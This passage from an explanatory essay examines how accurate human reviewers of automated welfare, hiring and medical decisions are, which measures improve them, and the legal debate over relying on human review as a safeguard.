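In Britain, even the number of people who could ask for a review is unknown. The ICO says there is no single, reliable count of the people affected by automated decisions and gives only "millions" as an order of magnitude. Central government lists its algorithmic tools in a public register, which had more than 100 entries by November 2025, but entries typically omit the number of cases a tool processes. Many systems in local government and health care do not appear in routine public statistics. Private companies add to the uncertainty if, like the employers in the recruitment study,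 they describe an automated decision as a human one, because they would then have no reason to count requests for a review they don't think they have to provide.

The limited evidence suggests that many people never get as far as asking for a review. Some people accused through MiDAS did not see the questionnaire until after the deadline. One jobseeker whom the Polish researchers interviewed did not know which profile he had, or that there were three. In Spain, only 35% of women knew their risk score, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*.

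Even a published success rate for challenges would leave out people who had good grounds to object but never did. Estimating their number would require checking a random sample of unchallenged decisions, and no controller or regulator appears to have published such a check.

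## What makes review more accurate?

An office whose reviewers miss most wrongful suspensions can change their training, what they see on their screens or how their work is organised. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), discusses the usual proposals at length. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) turns them into a self-assessment for the EU institutions. Completing the checklist does not prove that a system complies with the law, because the institutions assess themselves. It also does not prove that reviewers catch errors, because the evidence for the measures varies a great deal.

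### More suspicious or more discerning?

A reviewer may catch more errors because he has become better at telling wrong suspensions from right ones, or merely because he now distrusts every suspension. Psychologists separate the two with *signal detection theory*. Let h be the share of wrong suspensions that he reverses and f the share of right ones. His discernment is

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The reviewer in the earlier example reverses 40% of wrong suspensions and 5% of right ones, which gives −0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.39.

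Suppose a lecture on automation bias leads the reviewer to reverse 60% of the wrong suspensions but leaves his discernment at 1.39. Then z(f) = 0.25 − 1.39 = −1.14, so he now reverses about 13% of the right ones. Among 1,000 suspensions, 100 of them wrong, he corrects 60 and wrongly reverses about 115. The number of correct results falls from 895 to 845, even though the lecture had its intended effect.

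Many studies of automation bias report only that people checked more or accepted fewer recommendations, not whether their decisions improved. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies signal detection theory to AI advice. Participants had a high threshold for saying yes without a recommendation, and recommendations lowered it. Experts were more discerning than novices, but their threshold shifted too. Hiring experienced officers without changing the screen they work from may therefore solve only part of an office's problem.

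### Training on real failures

In the flight simulator, warning students that their aid could fail was not enough. The EDPS wants training to include real cases in which the system was wrong, with instructions on how to respond. The welfare office could give new reviewers twenty old files each, several with late payroll reports, and then show them which files they misjudged.

There is some evidence that people rely less on a system after experiencing its errors during training. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises experiments that found this in process control, the kind of work done in a plant's control room.

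Kupfer and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which people used a dashboard to choose job applicants. Some participants read beforehand that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest received only general information. Those who read about errors checked more thoroughly, but those who read about their responsibility did not. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, though this correlation may arise simply because careful people do both.

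The finding on responsibility casts doubt on relying on an on-screen notice that the final decision rests with the officer. Earlier flight-simulator research, however, found that responsibility for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. Perhaps people behave differently when they expect to answer for their results than when they have only read a reminder.

### Does it help to know about AI?

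The evidence for general courses on AI is weaker than the evidence for practice on failures. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft task that Kahn and colleagues later gave to the West Point cadets. They estimated that people with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. If they are right, a half-day introduction to AI could make reviewers worse at their job.

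This curve is weak evidence for that conclusion. It includes changes of answer whether the advice was right or wrong, and participants were not randomly assigned to learn about AI. There are also few people at its upper end, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. In the later study, after adjusting for whether someone was a cadet, Kahn and colleagues found that AI background made no significant difference to how often people followed wrong advice.

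*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss occurred in the three cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

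The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make the doctors safe, but not how much the training helped, because every doctor had taken the course.

Professional experience helps more, but even very experienced reviewers become much less accurate when a suggestion is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports figures from the mammogram study mentioned earlier, in which 27 radiologists read 50 images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

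Medicine is an indirect guide to profiling. A doctor can check a system's suggestion against the symptoms or image in front of her, while a benefits officer may need a document that isn't in the file to check one. But a payslip can settle a question about wages more conclusively than an image can settle a diagnosis.

### Judging the case before seeing the score

The EDPS suggests that an operator could record his own judgement before seeing the system's output. This should weaken anchoring. If he has written "no grounds to stop payments" and then sees a risk score of 0.81, he has to decide whether the score adds new information. The office also gets a record of how often he changes his mind.

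In the best-known test of such prompts, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared three designs that force people to think: participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, ask for it, or wait for it. In this study of 199 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with designs that simply showed the suggestion and an explanation. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an office that chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer might reject the most effective one.

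People who judge a case before seeing advice can still be misled by it. In the aircraft experiments, all participants answered before seeing the advice, and some then switched to a wrong answer.

It is also difficult to keep a benefits reviewer from knowing the model's result. If he receives only files that scored above 0.75, he knows roughly how the model scored each one before he opens it. The office could mix in files that the model did not flag. These take time to review, but they give him a reason to keep an open mind and may reveal fraud that the model missed.

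### Confidence scores and warning lights

The EDPS checklist asks whether outputs come with a confidence score, so that reviewers can concentrate on doubtful cases. The most relevant recent trial, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), supports a more elaborate version of this idea. The trial gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a traffic light. Three language models from different families produced the ratings.

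Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small or substantial. The doctors received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is impossible to tell which one helped.

The traffic light is essentially a second opinion from other models, so it can only catch errors that those models detect. It might have warned the welfare office about a badly estimated weight, but it would probably not have helped the claimant. Three models given the same wrong wage record would probably all find a mismatch, and the light would be green. A simple rule that turns the light red whenever an employer's report arrived late would be a better warning for that kind of error.

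### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations can make people readier to accept a wrong output. Gagan Bansal and colleagues observed this effect in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). They also found that people and AI together did better than either alone, but that explanations did not increase that gain. The EDPS also cites a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants. When the system recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited, easily readable explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately.

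According to the EDPS, however, Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance, and that people value them most when they have something to gain, the task is hard and the explanation is simple.

These findings may be compatible if an explanation's effect depends on whether it makes checking easier. An officer who reads "The database shows €0 for March and €2,300 for April" knows which two payslips to open, whereas "High risk because of irregular income" only gives him a reason to agree. Kupfer and colleagues similarly recommend showing reviewers data that is less aggregated.

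Accuracy also depends on how much effort it takes to correct an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Systems like those in Poland and at the British Home Office make officials justify disagreement but not agreement. The experiment supports a simple change to such systems, which is to ask for a short reason in both cases.

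### Time, and what it costs

The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during review, and "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions. It does not specify a maximum number of cases. The ICO also asks for a "manageable caseload" in *Human review*, part of its AI audit toolkit.

A maximum caseload does little good if managers also set a high minimum. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent them debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Many employees processed the notices without proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

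Reviewers also need a reason to use the time they have. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Three studies did find the bias under similar conditions, but their evidence for it was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check properly. Expertise could also explain the difference, so this is only modest evidence that motivation matters.

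The following calculation is illustrative. It assumes that an officer costs €40 an hour and works 1,650 hours a year.

| 1,000 reviews | 5 minutes each | 45 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 83 | 750 |
| Share of one officer's year | 5% | 45% |
| Cost | €3,300 | €30,000 |

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 suspensions are wrong, and reviewers catch 20 of them in short reviews and 60 in long ones. The long reviews cost the office about €26,700 more and correct 40 more errors, or roughly €670 for each extra correction. That is probably good value when the claimant would otherwise lose several months' rent money. If only 10 suspensions are wrong and the catch rates stay the same, each extra correction costs about €6,700.

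Nobody seems to have measured how many errors benefits reviewers catch in 5 minutes compared with 45, so an office would have to measure this itself. It need not give every case the same amount of time, because checking the date of a payroll report takes a few minutes, while resolving a dispute about undeclared cash wages may take days.

### A second reviewer

For decisions with legal effects or a high impact, the EDPS checklist asks for more than one person to review the case independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements. The benefit depends heavily on that procedure. Suppose each reviewer reverses 40% of wrong suspensions and 5% of right ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

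| Rule | Wrong suspensions reversed, of 100 | Right suspensions reversed, of 900 | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| Either of two can reverse | 64 | 88 | 876 |
| Both must agree to reverse | 16 | 2 | 914 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 35 | 7 | 929 |

(Because of rounding, the last row does not add up exactly.)

If either reviewer can restore payments, the office protects the largest number of honest claimants but pays many more people who are not entitled. If both must agree, it makes fewer mistakes overall, but 84 of the 100 wrongly suspended people remain without their payments. Adding a third reviewer gives the highest number of correct decisions, but it requires about 2,130 reviews instead of 1,000. At 45 minutes each, all the reviews would take about 1,600 hours, nearly a full year's work for one officer.

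Real reviewers' mistakes are related because they see the same score and the same incomplete file. If nobody asks for the payslips, a second reviewer misses the late report as easily as the first. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Those crews decided jointly, so separate reviews may still help, but the result is a reason not to show the second reviewer the first one's conclusion. The EDPS describes a parallel procedure in which neither reviewer knows what the other decided. The office could go further and give the second reviewer the payslips but not the score.

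### Freedom to disagree

According to the EDPS checklist, reviewers should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a general fault. An officer who noticed that one employer's late reports had led to dozens of suspensions could have used this power. The checklist also tells organisations to investigate the causes of a failure instead of looking for a scapegoat.

The argument for protecting reviewers comes mainly from cases where they were unprotected, such as the Polish advisers who rarely corrected profiles after a trainer had warned them about the consequences. There seems to be no experiment comparing protected and unprotected reviewers. Protection may make careless overrides more common, so an office should still check whether overrides are right.

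### Planted errors

The EDPS checklist suggests tracking how often reviewers override the system and how many errors they detect. To measure detection, the office needs cases whose correct answers it already knows, and it can plant some among the reviewers' regular cases.

Suppose an office takes 50 old suspensions that thorough investigations have shown to be wrong, disguises them and mixes them with 1,000 new cases. If the reviewers reverse 20 of the 50, their detection rate is 20/50 = 40%. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and it would fall to about 7 points with 200 planted cases. The office can therefore measure its team's detection rate fairly quickly, but not each officer's.

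It should also plant suspensions that it knows to be right, to find out how often reviewers reverse those. If o is the override rate on real cases, it can then estimate the share of real suspensions that are wrong:

e = (o − f) / (h − f)

If reviewers override 8.5% of all suspensions, catch 40% of the wrong ones and reverse 5% of the right ones, the estimated share of wrong suspensions is (0.085 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05) = 10%. This estimate depends on how realistic the planted cases are. If the office plants obvious errors, it will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch and underestimate how many its model makes.

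Planted errors also change how people work. Airports use Threat Image Projection, software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. Laboratory research suggests why this could help. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity mainly made people more ready to answer that nothing was there. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped them resist this tendency afterwards.

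In the earlier example, 1% of suspensions were wrong and a reviewer needed fifty hours to find one. Planting 50 errors among 1,000 cases raises the share of wrong ones to 60 in 1,050, or 5.7%, so the reviewer can find one about every nine hours. But the detection rate is then measured on reviewers who see errors more often than usual, and it may fall if the office stops planting them. Too many planted errors could also make reviewers distrust correct suspensions.

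The office has to remove the planted cases before they affect anyone's payments. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. If managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers may put more effort into spotting planted cases than into examining files.

The ICO suggests a related option, "mystery shopping", in which organisations feed in deliberately misleading information to check that the human's input is meaningful. The ICO's description is brief and not entirely clear. For review on request, a tester could pose as a claimant, object to a suspension and send in payslips that prove her case. The benefits office would learn whether the reviewer opens the attachments and phones the employer, which it cannot test with a planted file alone.

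### Sampling decisions that nobody challenged

Better reviewers don't help people who never ask for a review, such as the 4,000 in the earlier example who did not object to their suspension, 200 of whom were innocent. The EDPS checklist recommends auditing a sample of decisions and gives 10% as an example. A random 10% sample of these cases would include 400 suspensions, about 20 of them wrongful. From that result, the office could estimate that between about 120 and 280 of the 4,000 had wrongly lost their payments.

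At 45 minutes per file, auditing the sample takes 300 hours, which is worthwhile only if the auditors investigate more thoroughly than the ordinary reviewers. If they also caught only 40% of errors, they would find eight of the 20 and underestimate the problem by more than half. The EDPS warns that sampling happens after the decision and can leave people outside the sample without a remedy. It recommends representative samples, more checks in high-risk or uncertain cases, and using the findings to change the system. If most of the 20 errors came from late payroll reports, the office could search all 4,000 files for the same fault.

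### Which measures have the best evidence?

This ranking is a judgement about how well the evidence shows that each measure makes reviewers more accurate. It leaves out sampling, which finds errors that reviewers never saw. Explanations rank low despite many experiments, because the results conflict. A low rank does not always mean that an office should wait for better research. For example, protecting reviewers from reprisals costs little, so it would be unreasonable to require a randomised trial first.

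| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making corrections as easy as approvals | Randomised experiment with 2,784 people | They labelled data and did not decide about people |
| 2 | Practice on real failures, or specific information about them | Process-control experiments and the hiring study by Kupfer and colleagues | Mostly measures checking or reliance, not accuracy |
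| 3 | Judging first and other prompts to think | Experiment with 199 people | Not tested on benefits or credit reviewers; people dislike the most effective designs |
| 4 | Case-specific warnings | Randomised trial with 72 doctors | Tested two cues together; may miss errors in shared data |
| 5 | Planted errors | Laboratory research on rare targets | Little evidence on reviewers of profiling |
| 6 | More time for each case | Research on time pressure, and cases such as Robodebt | No measured gain per extra minute |
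| 7 | A second independent reviewer | Calculation that assumes unrelated mistakes | Crews in a simulator did no better than individuals |
| 8 | Protection for reviewers who disagree | Records of what happens without it | No experiment |
| 9 | Explanations of the output | Many experiments | Can increase acceptance of wrong outputs |
| 10 | General AI courses and reminders of responsibility | Survey experiments and the hiring study | Little sign that either improves decisions |

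## Should human review be relied on as a safeguard?

None of the measures in that ranking makes reviewers reliable. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about what to conclude from this, partly because they want different things from review.

The preparatory papers for the 1995 Data Protection Directive show that the European Commission gave two reasons for human review (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022, *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*). In 1990, it wanted people to be able to influence important decisions about them, which they could not do if institutions decided solely on the basis of a person's "data shadow". In 1992, it worried that an official might give sophisticated software too much weight and so abdicate responsibility.

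A review can achieve one of these aims without achieving the other. If the reviewer listens to the claimant and restarts her payments, the claimant has influenced the decision. But the office may still not know how many of its other suspensions are wrong, in which case it has little control over its decisions.

### A hearing for its own sake

The computer scientist Reuben Binns makes the case for review that depends least on accuracy. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) examines individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. It concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully achieve this. Even if the office cut its error rate from 10% to 1%, the claimant's 0.81 would still describe people whose records resemble hers, and she could still complain that nobody had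 considered her own case.

According to Lazcoz and de Hert, Binns proposes a division of labour in which the algorithm finds patterns across many cases and the reviewer considers the circumstances of the individual case.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) write that American proposals for regulating AI focus largely on systemic rules and on checks before use. They also want individuals to have a right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, the constitutional principle that the state must follow a fair procedure before it takes something important from a person. The claimant would have reason to want both, because auditors might find that 10% of suspensions are wrong and judge that rate tolerable, without restoring the money she needs for rent.

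One objection is that people generalise too. The officer who phones the employer because he has seen fifty late payroll reports is generalising from earlier cases, and the claimant benefits. Unlike the formula, though, he can treat a fact nobody foresaw as relevant. This claim is narrower than Binns's but easier to defend.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that taking part in a decision has much value of its own. He points out that even a criminal defendant usually takes part through a lawyer, and that one who represents herself has to follow the court's formalities. He also questions whether people get more respect from a human. In a mass system such as welfare, an impersonal decision could be less humiliating than one made by a powerful stranger, who may rank someone in a few minutes, air her failings and perhaps take a dislike to her.

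The claimant, who had to tell an official about a violent partner, might agree with him. But his argument supports letting her choose, and review on request already does that. It is also a stronger objection to review by a hurried official than to review by one with time to listen.

Experiments on what people consider fair give some support to the hearing but very little to a routine sign-off. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee found that people thought managers and algorithms equally fair at scheduling and assigning work, but thought algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020), David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon found that people expected an algorithm to ignore context and anything it could not easily count, which probably explains the difference.

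Those experiments compared a human with an algorithm. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues studied human oversight more directly in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), where 267 people judged an imaginary loan decision. Participants considered the procedure fairer when the applicant could contest the result, but there was no evidence that human oversight made a difference. The study was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect, but its findings suggest that people value being able to contest a decision more than knowing that a human oversaw it.

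However, perceived fairness is a poor guide to whether decisions are correct. Suppose two offices each wrongly suspend payments to 100 people. The first has courteous reviewers who listen to everyone and restart ten payments, while the second corrects its database without speaking to anyone and restarts sixty. Claimants might well rate the first office higher, and a manager who relied on their ratings would copy the system that corrected fewer errors.

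This is a good reason not to judge review by satisfaction surveys. It also limits the argument that the office owes the claimant a hearing whatever the effect on accuracy, though it doesn't show that the hearing is worthless. A reviewer who cannot recognise that a payslip settles the matter has not judged her case on its merits, even if he listened kindly. So even people who value the hearing for its own sake need a reviewer who responds to evidence.

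### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, thinks requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that the evidence does not support any of these approaches, and that such policies make the public and policymakers comfortable with systems they should reject.

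His discussion of overrides shows how this happens. If a system is so unreliable that staff must often correct it, or if it leaves out something essential to the decision, the agency should fix it or stop using it. A policy that tells staff to override the system when necessary lets the agency keep using it without fixing it.

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it isn't allowed to change any. By relying on the judge's discretion, the court avoided deciding whether the score was good enough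 to use.

In *Liable, but not in control?* (2019), Ben Wagner uses the term *quasi-automation* for systems in which a person formally decides but in practice works as a rubber stamp. In a later editorial, *Humans in the loop* (2025), Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute ask what options, data and time the person has, and how much liability she carries.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop". Control engineers use it for a feedback loop, in which a controller adjusts a machine and sensors measure the result to guide the next adjustment. A supervisor in that loop sees the effect of her instructions. Decisions about people don't normally provide this feedback, and an officer who upholds a suspension rarely learns whether he was right. Wilson and colleagues compare the reassuring use of the phrase to greenwashing. They advise readers to ask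 what effect the human is supposed to have and whether anyone has evidence of it.

The British welfare department would fail that test because it had not measured how often its staff catch wrongly flagged claims. An honest office that has not yet measured anything would also fail, which seems fair because it has no basis for reassuring anybody. *Humanwashing* contains no new data on reviewers.

Relying on human review can also harm staff. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that operators absorb the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology and the people behind it. Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy"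 investigative work and said the department had disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. But the chief had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the detective was not among those who decided to buy and use it.

This criticism is much stronger against review before the decision than against review on request. An officer who signs 10,000 suspensions a year gives the office someone to blame for all of them. The reviewer who reopens the claimant's case did not cause her suspension, and his written reasons may even be evidence against whoever chose the threshold. The office might also keep its model even if it had no reviewers to point to. Michigan ran its fraud system without reviewers for almost two years. Green says the answer is "certainly not" to remove human oversight and let algorithms run on their own.

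### Who has to prove that review works?

Green would instead make an agency justify the system before using it. It would first ask whether the use is one that society should rule out altogether, as he thinks it should rule out facial recognition by the police. If not, the division of work would depend on how much individual discretion the decision needs, and on whether rigorous and open tests have shown the algorithm to be trustworthy:

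| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps where research shows a benefit |

One office's decisions can fall into more than one cell. Checking whether someone earned more than €1,400 requires almost no discretion, while deciding whether a hardship clause applies requires a great deal.

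If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it in quick laboratory experiments with laypeople, then in experiments with the officials who would use the system, and monitoring it once it is in use. The agency would publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. One of his models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Until an agency proves that its human oversight works, everyone should assume that it does not.

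That presumption matters most when the results are unclear, as they often will be. Suppose officers decide 1,000 old files without the model and get 86% right, and others decide 1,000 with it and get 88% right. If the decisions are independent, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / 1,000 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

The model could be making officers anywhere from almost one point worse to nearly five points better. The office may go ahead if critics have to prove harm, but if the office has to prove a benefit, it must run a larger test or do without the model.

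Green's proposal has practical problems. Laypeople may be poor substitutes for officers, a laboratory experiment doesn't reproduce the pressure of a backlog, and a small town may be unable to afford either experiment. Testing oversight in regulatory sandboxes might spread the cost. Baldini suggests such tests in *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, an outline of doctoral research in progress. In a sandbox, organisations try out a technology for a limited time under an authority's supervision.

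A more basic limit is that the elected body approves a system, not a decision about one person. The claimant's employer would have reported late whether or not the city council had voted for the model. Green's process could replace the reviewer as the reason for trusting the system, but the claimant would still need someone to check her payslips.

Lazcoz and de Hert think EU law already puts much of the burden on the controller. The GDPR requires the controller to be able to show that it complies and, before it starts high-risk processing, to carry out a *data protection impact assessment*, a written analysis of the risks. They propose that the controller use this assessment to find out whether reviewers make decisions fairer or more accurate, and repeat it while the system is in use. If reviewers routinely follow the output, the controller should try another arrangement. If none works, its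 decisions are solely automated, and Article 22 prohibits them unless an exception applies.

This gives a failed review a legal consequence, which Green's critics and supporters should both welcome. A lender without a valid ground for automated decisions would have to stop making them. The consequence might be mild for the welfare office, because a statute may authorise it to decide automatically anyway. Lazcoz and de Hert also acknowledge that these assessments are mainly self-assessments, and an office that has already paid for its model may not judge impartially whether its staff can control it.

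### When the model is more accurate than the reviewer

Huq argues that every automated decision involves people, who choose the type of model, collect and label the training data, and adjust the result. A right to a human decision adds human judgement at a particular moment, after the system has classified someone. He finds no general reason to insist on judgement at that moment, whether for accuracy, participation and reasons, the quality of state decisions or wider social effects.

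On accuracy, he argues that where people and machine learning can do the same task, the machine will often make fewer mistakes overall. He excludes questions of cause and value, for which these tools are badly suited. A right to replace the better decision-maker with a worse one can then hurt the people it is meant to protect. He cites Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human choices in 2018 and found far fewer defective pipes.

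Evidence about pipes may not apply to people, and Huq's evidence on predicting human behaviour dates from 2020 or earlier. Newer evidence on profiling, from 2025, is mixed. Most recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment would have done better by always following the AI, but Amsterdam's welfare model did no better than the city's caseworkers. So a controller cannot assume that it is in the situation Huq describes, and has to test its own system against its own staff.

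Where the system does outperform human reviewers, Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. A claimant could then challenge a model if its score of 0.81 corresponded to an actual risk of 50%. Winning would help everyone with that score, whereas review on request would help only those who asked for it.

Whether a score is calibrated depends on which people a court counts together. Suppose 100 claimants score 0.81, and 81 of them have committed fraud. Ten of the 100 moved house to escape violence, and only one of those ten has committed fraud, compared with 80 of the other 90 (89%). A court that checked all 100 together would find the score perfectly calibrated, although it overstates the rate of fraud among the ten by a factor of about eight. Someone would find this error only if they thought to check people who had fled violence separately,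 and the person most likely to think of that is a reviewer who has heard their reasons for moving.

The right would also do little about wrong data. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. A model can be well calibrated across thousands of applicants and still make this kind of mistake, for example about a claimant whose wages appear in the wrong month. Huq's right may well help a loan applicant more than a second opinion would, but when the facts are in dispute, it is a poor substitute for a phone call to check them.

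### Can one complaint expose a fault that affects many?

Defenders of individual challenges often say that these challenges help other people too. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. The article discusses a report of the same name by Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) on contesting government AI.

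An office can rely on human review as a safeguard only if someone examines the challenges together. Suppose one employer's late reports cause the office to wrongly suspend payments to 200 people, and 40 of them object. If the office divides those cases among 20 reviewers, each corrects two errors and has no reason to suspect a pattern, and the other 160 people remain unpaid. If the reviewers also record the cause of each error and a colleague counts the causes every month, the office can identify the employer from the 40 cases and find the other 160 with a database search.

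Discrimination shows only in a comparison between groups, so counting causes does not reveal it. Finding it takes an audit, or a complaint by people who can demand figures for the whole group. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for recognising affected groups as rights holders, including several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. An association of migrants could then challenge the model without first finding a member who had lost her benefit and was willing to sue. It would still be unclear who may speak for the group when its members disagree, as some might want the office to correct the weights and others might want it to scrap the model.

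Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price therefore want the law to regulate the whole arrangement of people and machines. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023) they criticise policymakers who see that an algorithm is bad at something and simply add a human who is supposed to be good at it, because the combination has problems of its own. They also list roles the human might have, such as correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting dignity or taking responsibility. An office should decide which of these it wants before it hires anybody, because the best person for one may be unsuitable for another. A statistician might quickly discover a bias against people born abroad but be bad at talking to a frightened claimant.

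Johann Laux adds that human oversight should not depend on trusting the reviewers. His *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* borrows from democratic theory, where constitutions limit and check officials on the assumption that some will be incompetent or have bad incentives. Baum and Laux (2026) apply similar thinking to the officer whose approval the system needs. He is part of the process he is supposed to oversee, so he has less distance from it. They suggest dividing oversight into layers, with one person monitoring individual decisions, another looking for patterns in the system's behaviour, and a third checking compliance with the law and the organisation's own rules.

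Somebody still has to review individual decisions. Baum and Laux point out that a periodic audit changes the system's future decisions but not those it has already made, so it would not help a claimant who needs her payments this month.

Adding layers of review also adds people who can rubber-stamp a decision. An auditor who accepts the office's own figures is no better than an officer who accepts the score, yet the public is more reassured by three signatures than by one. Baum and Laux require an overseer to be able to reduce the risks "substantially", but they concede that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". The planted errors and random samples described earlier would at least show how many mistakes each layer finds, if someone outside the office ran them.

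Lazcoz and de Hert describe their approach as trial and error, and accept that if effective and accountable human intervention proves impossible, data protection law will need better remedies.
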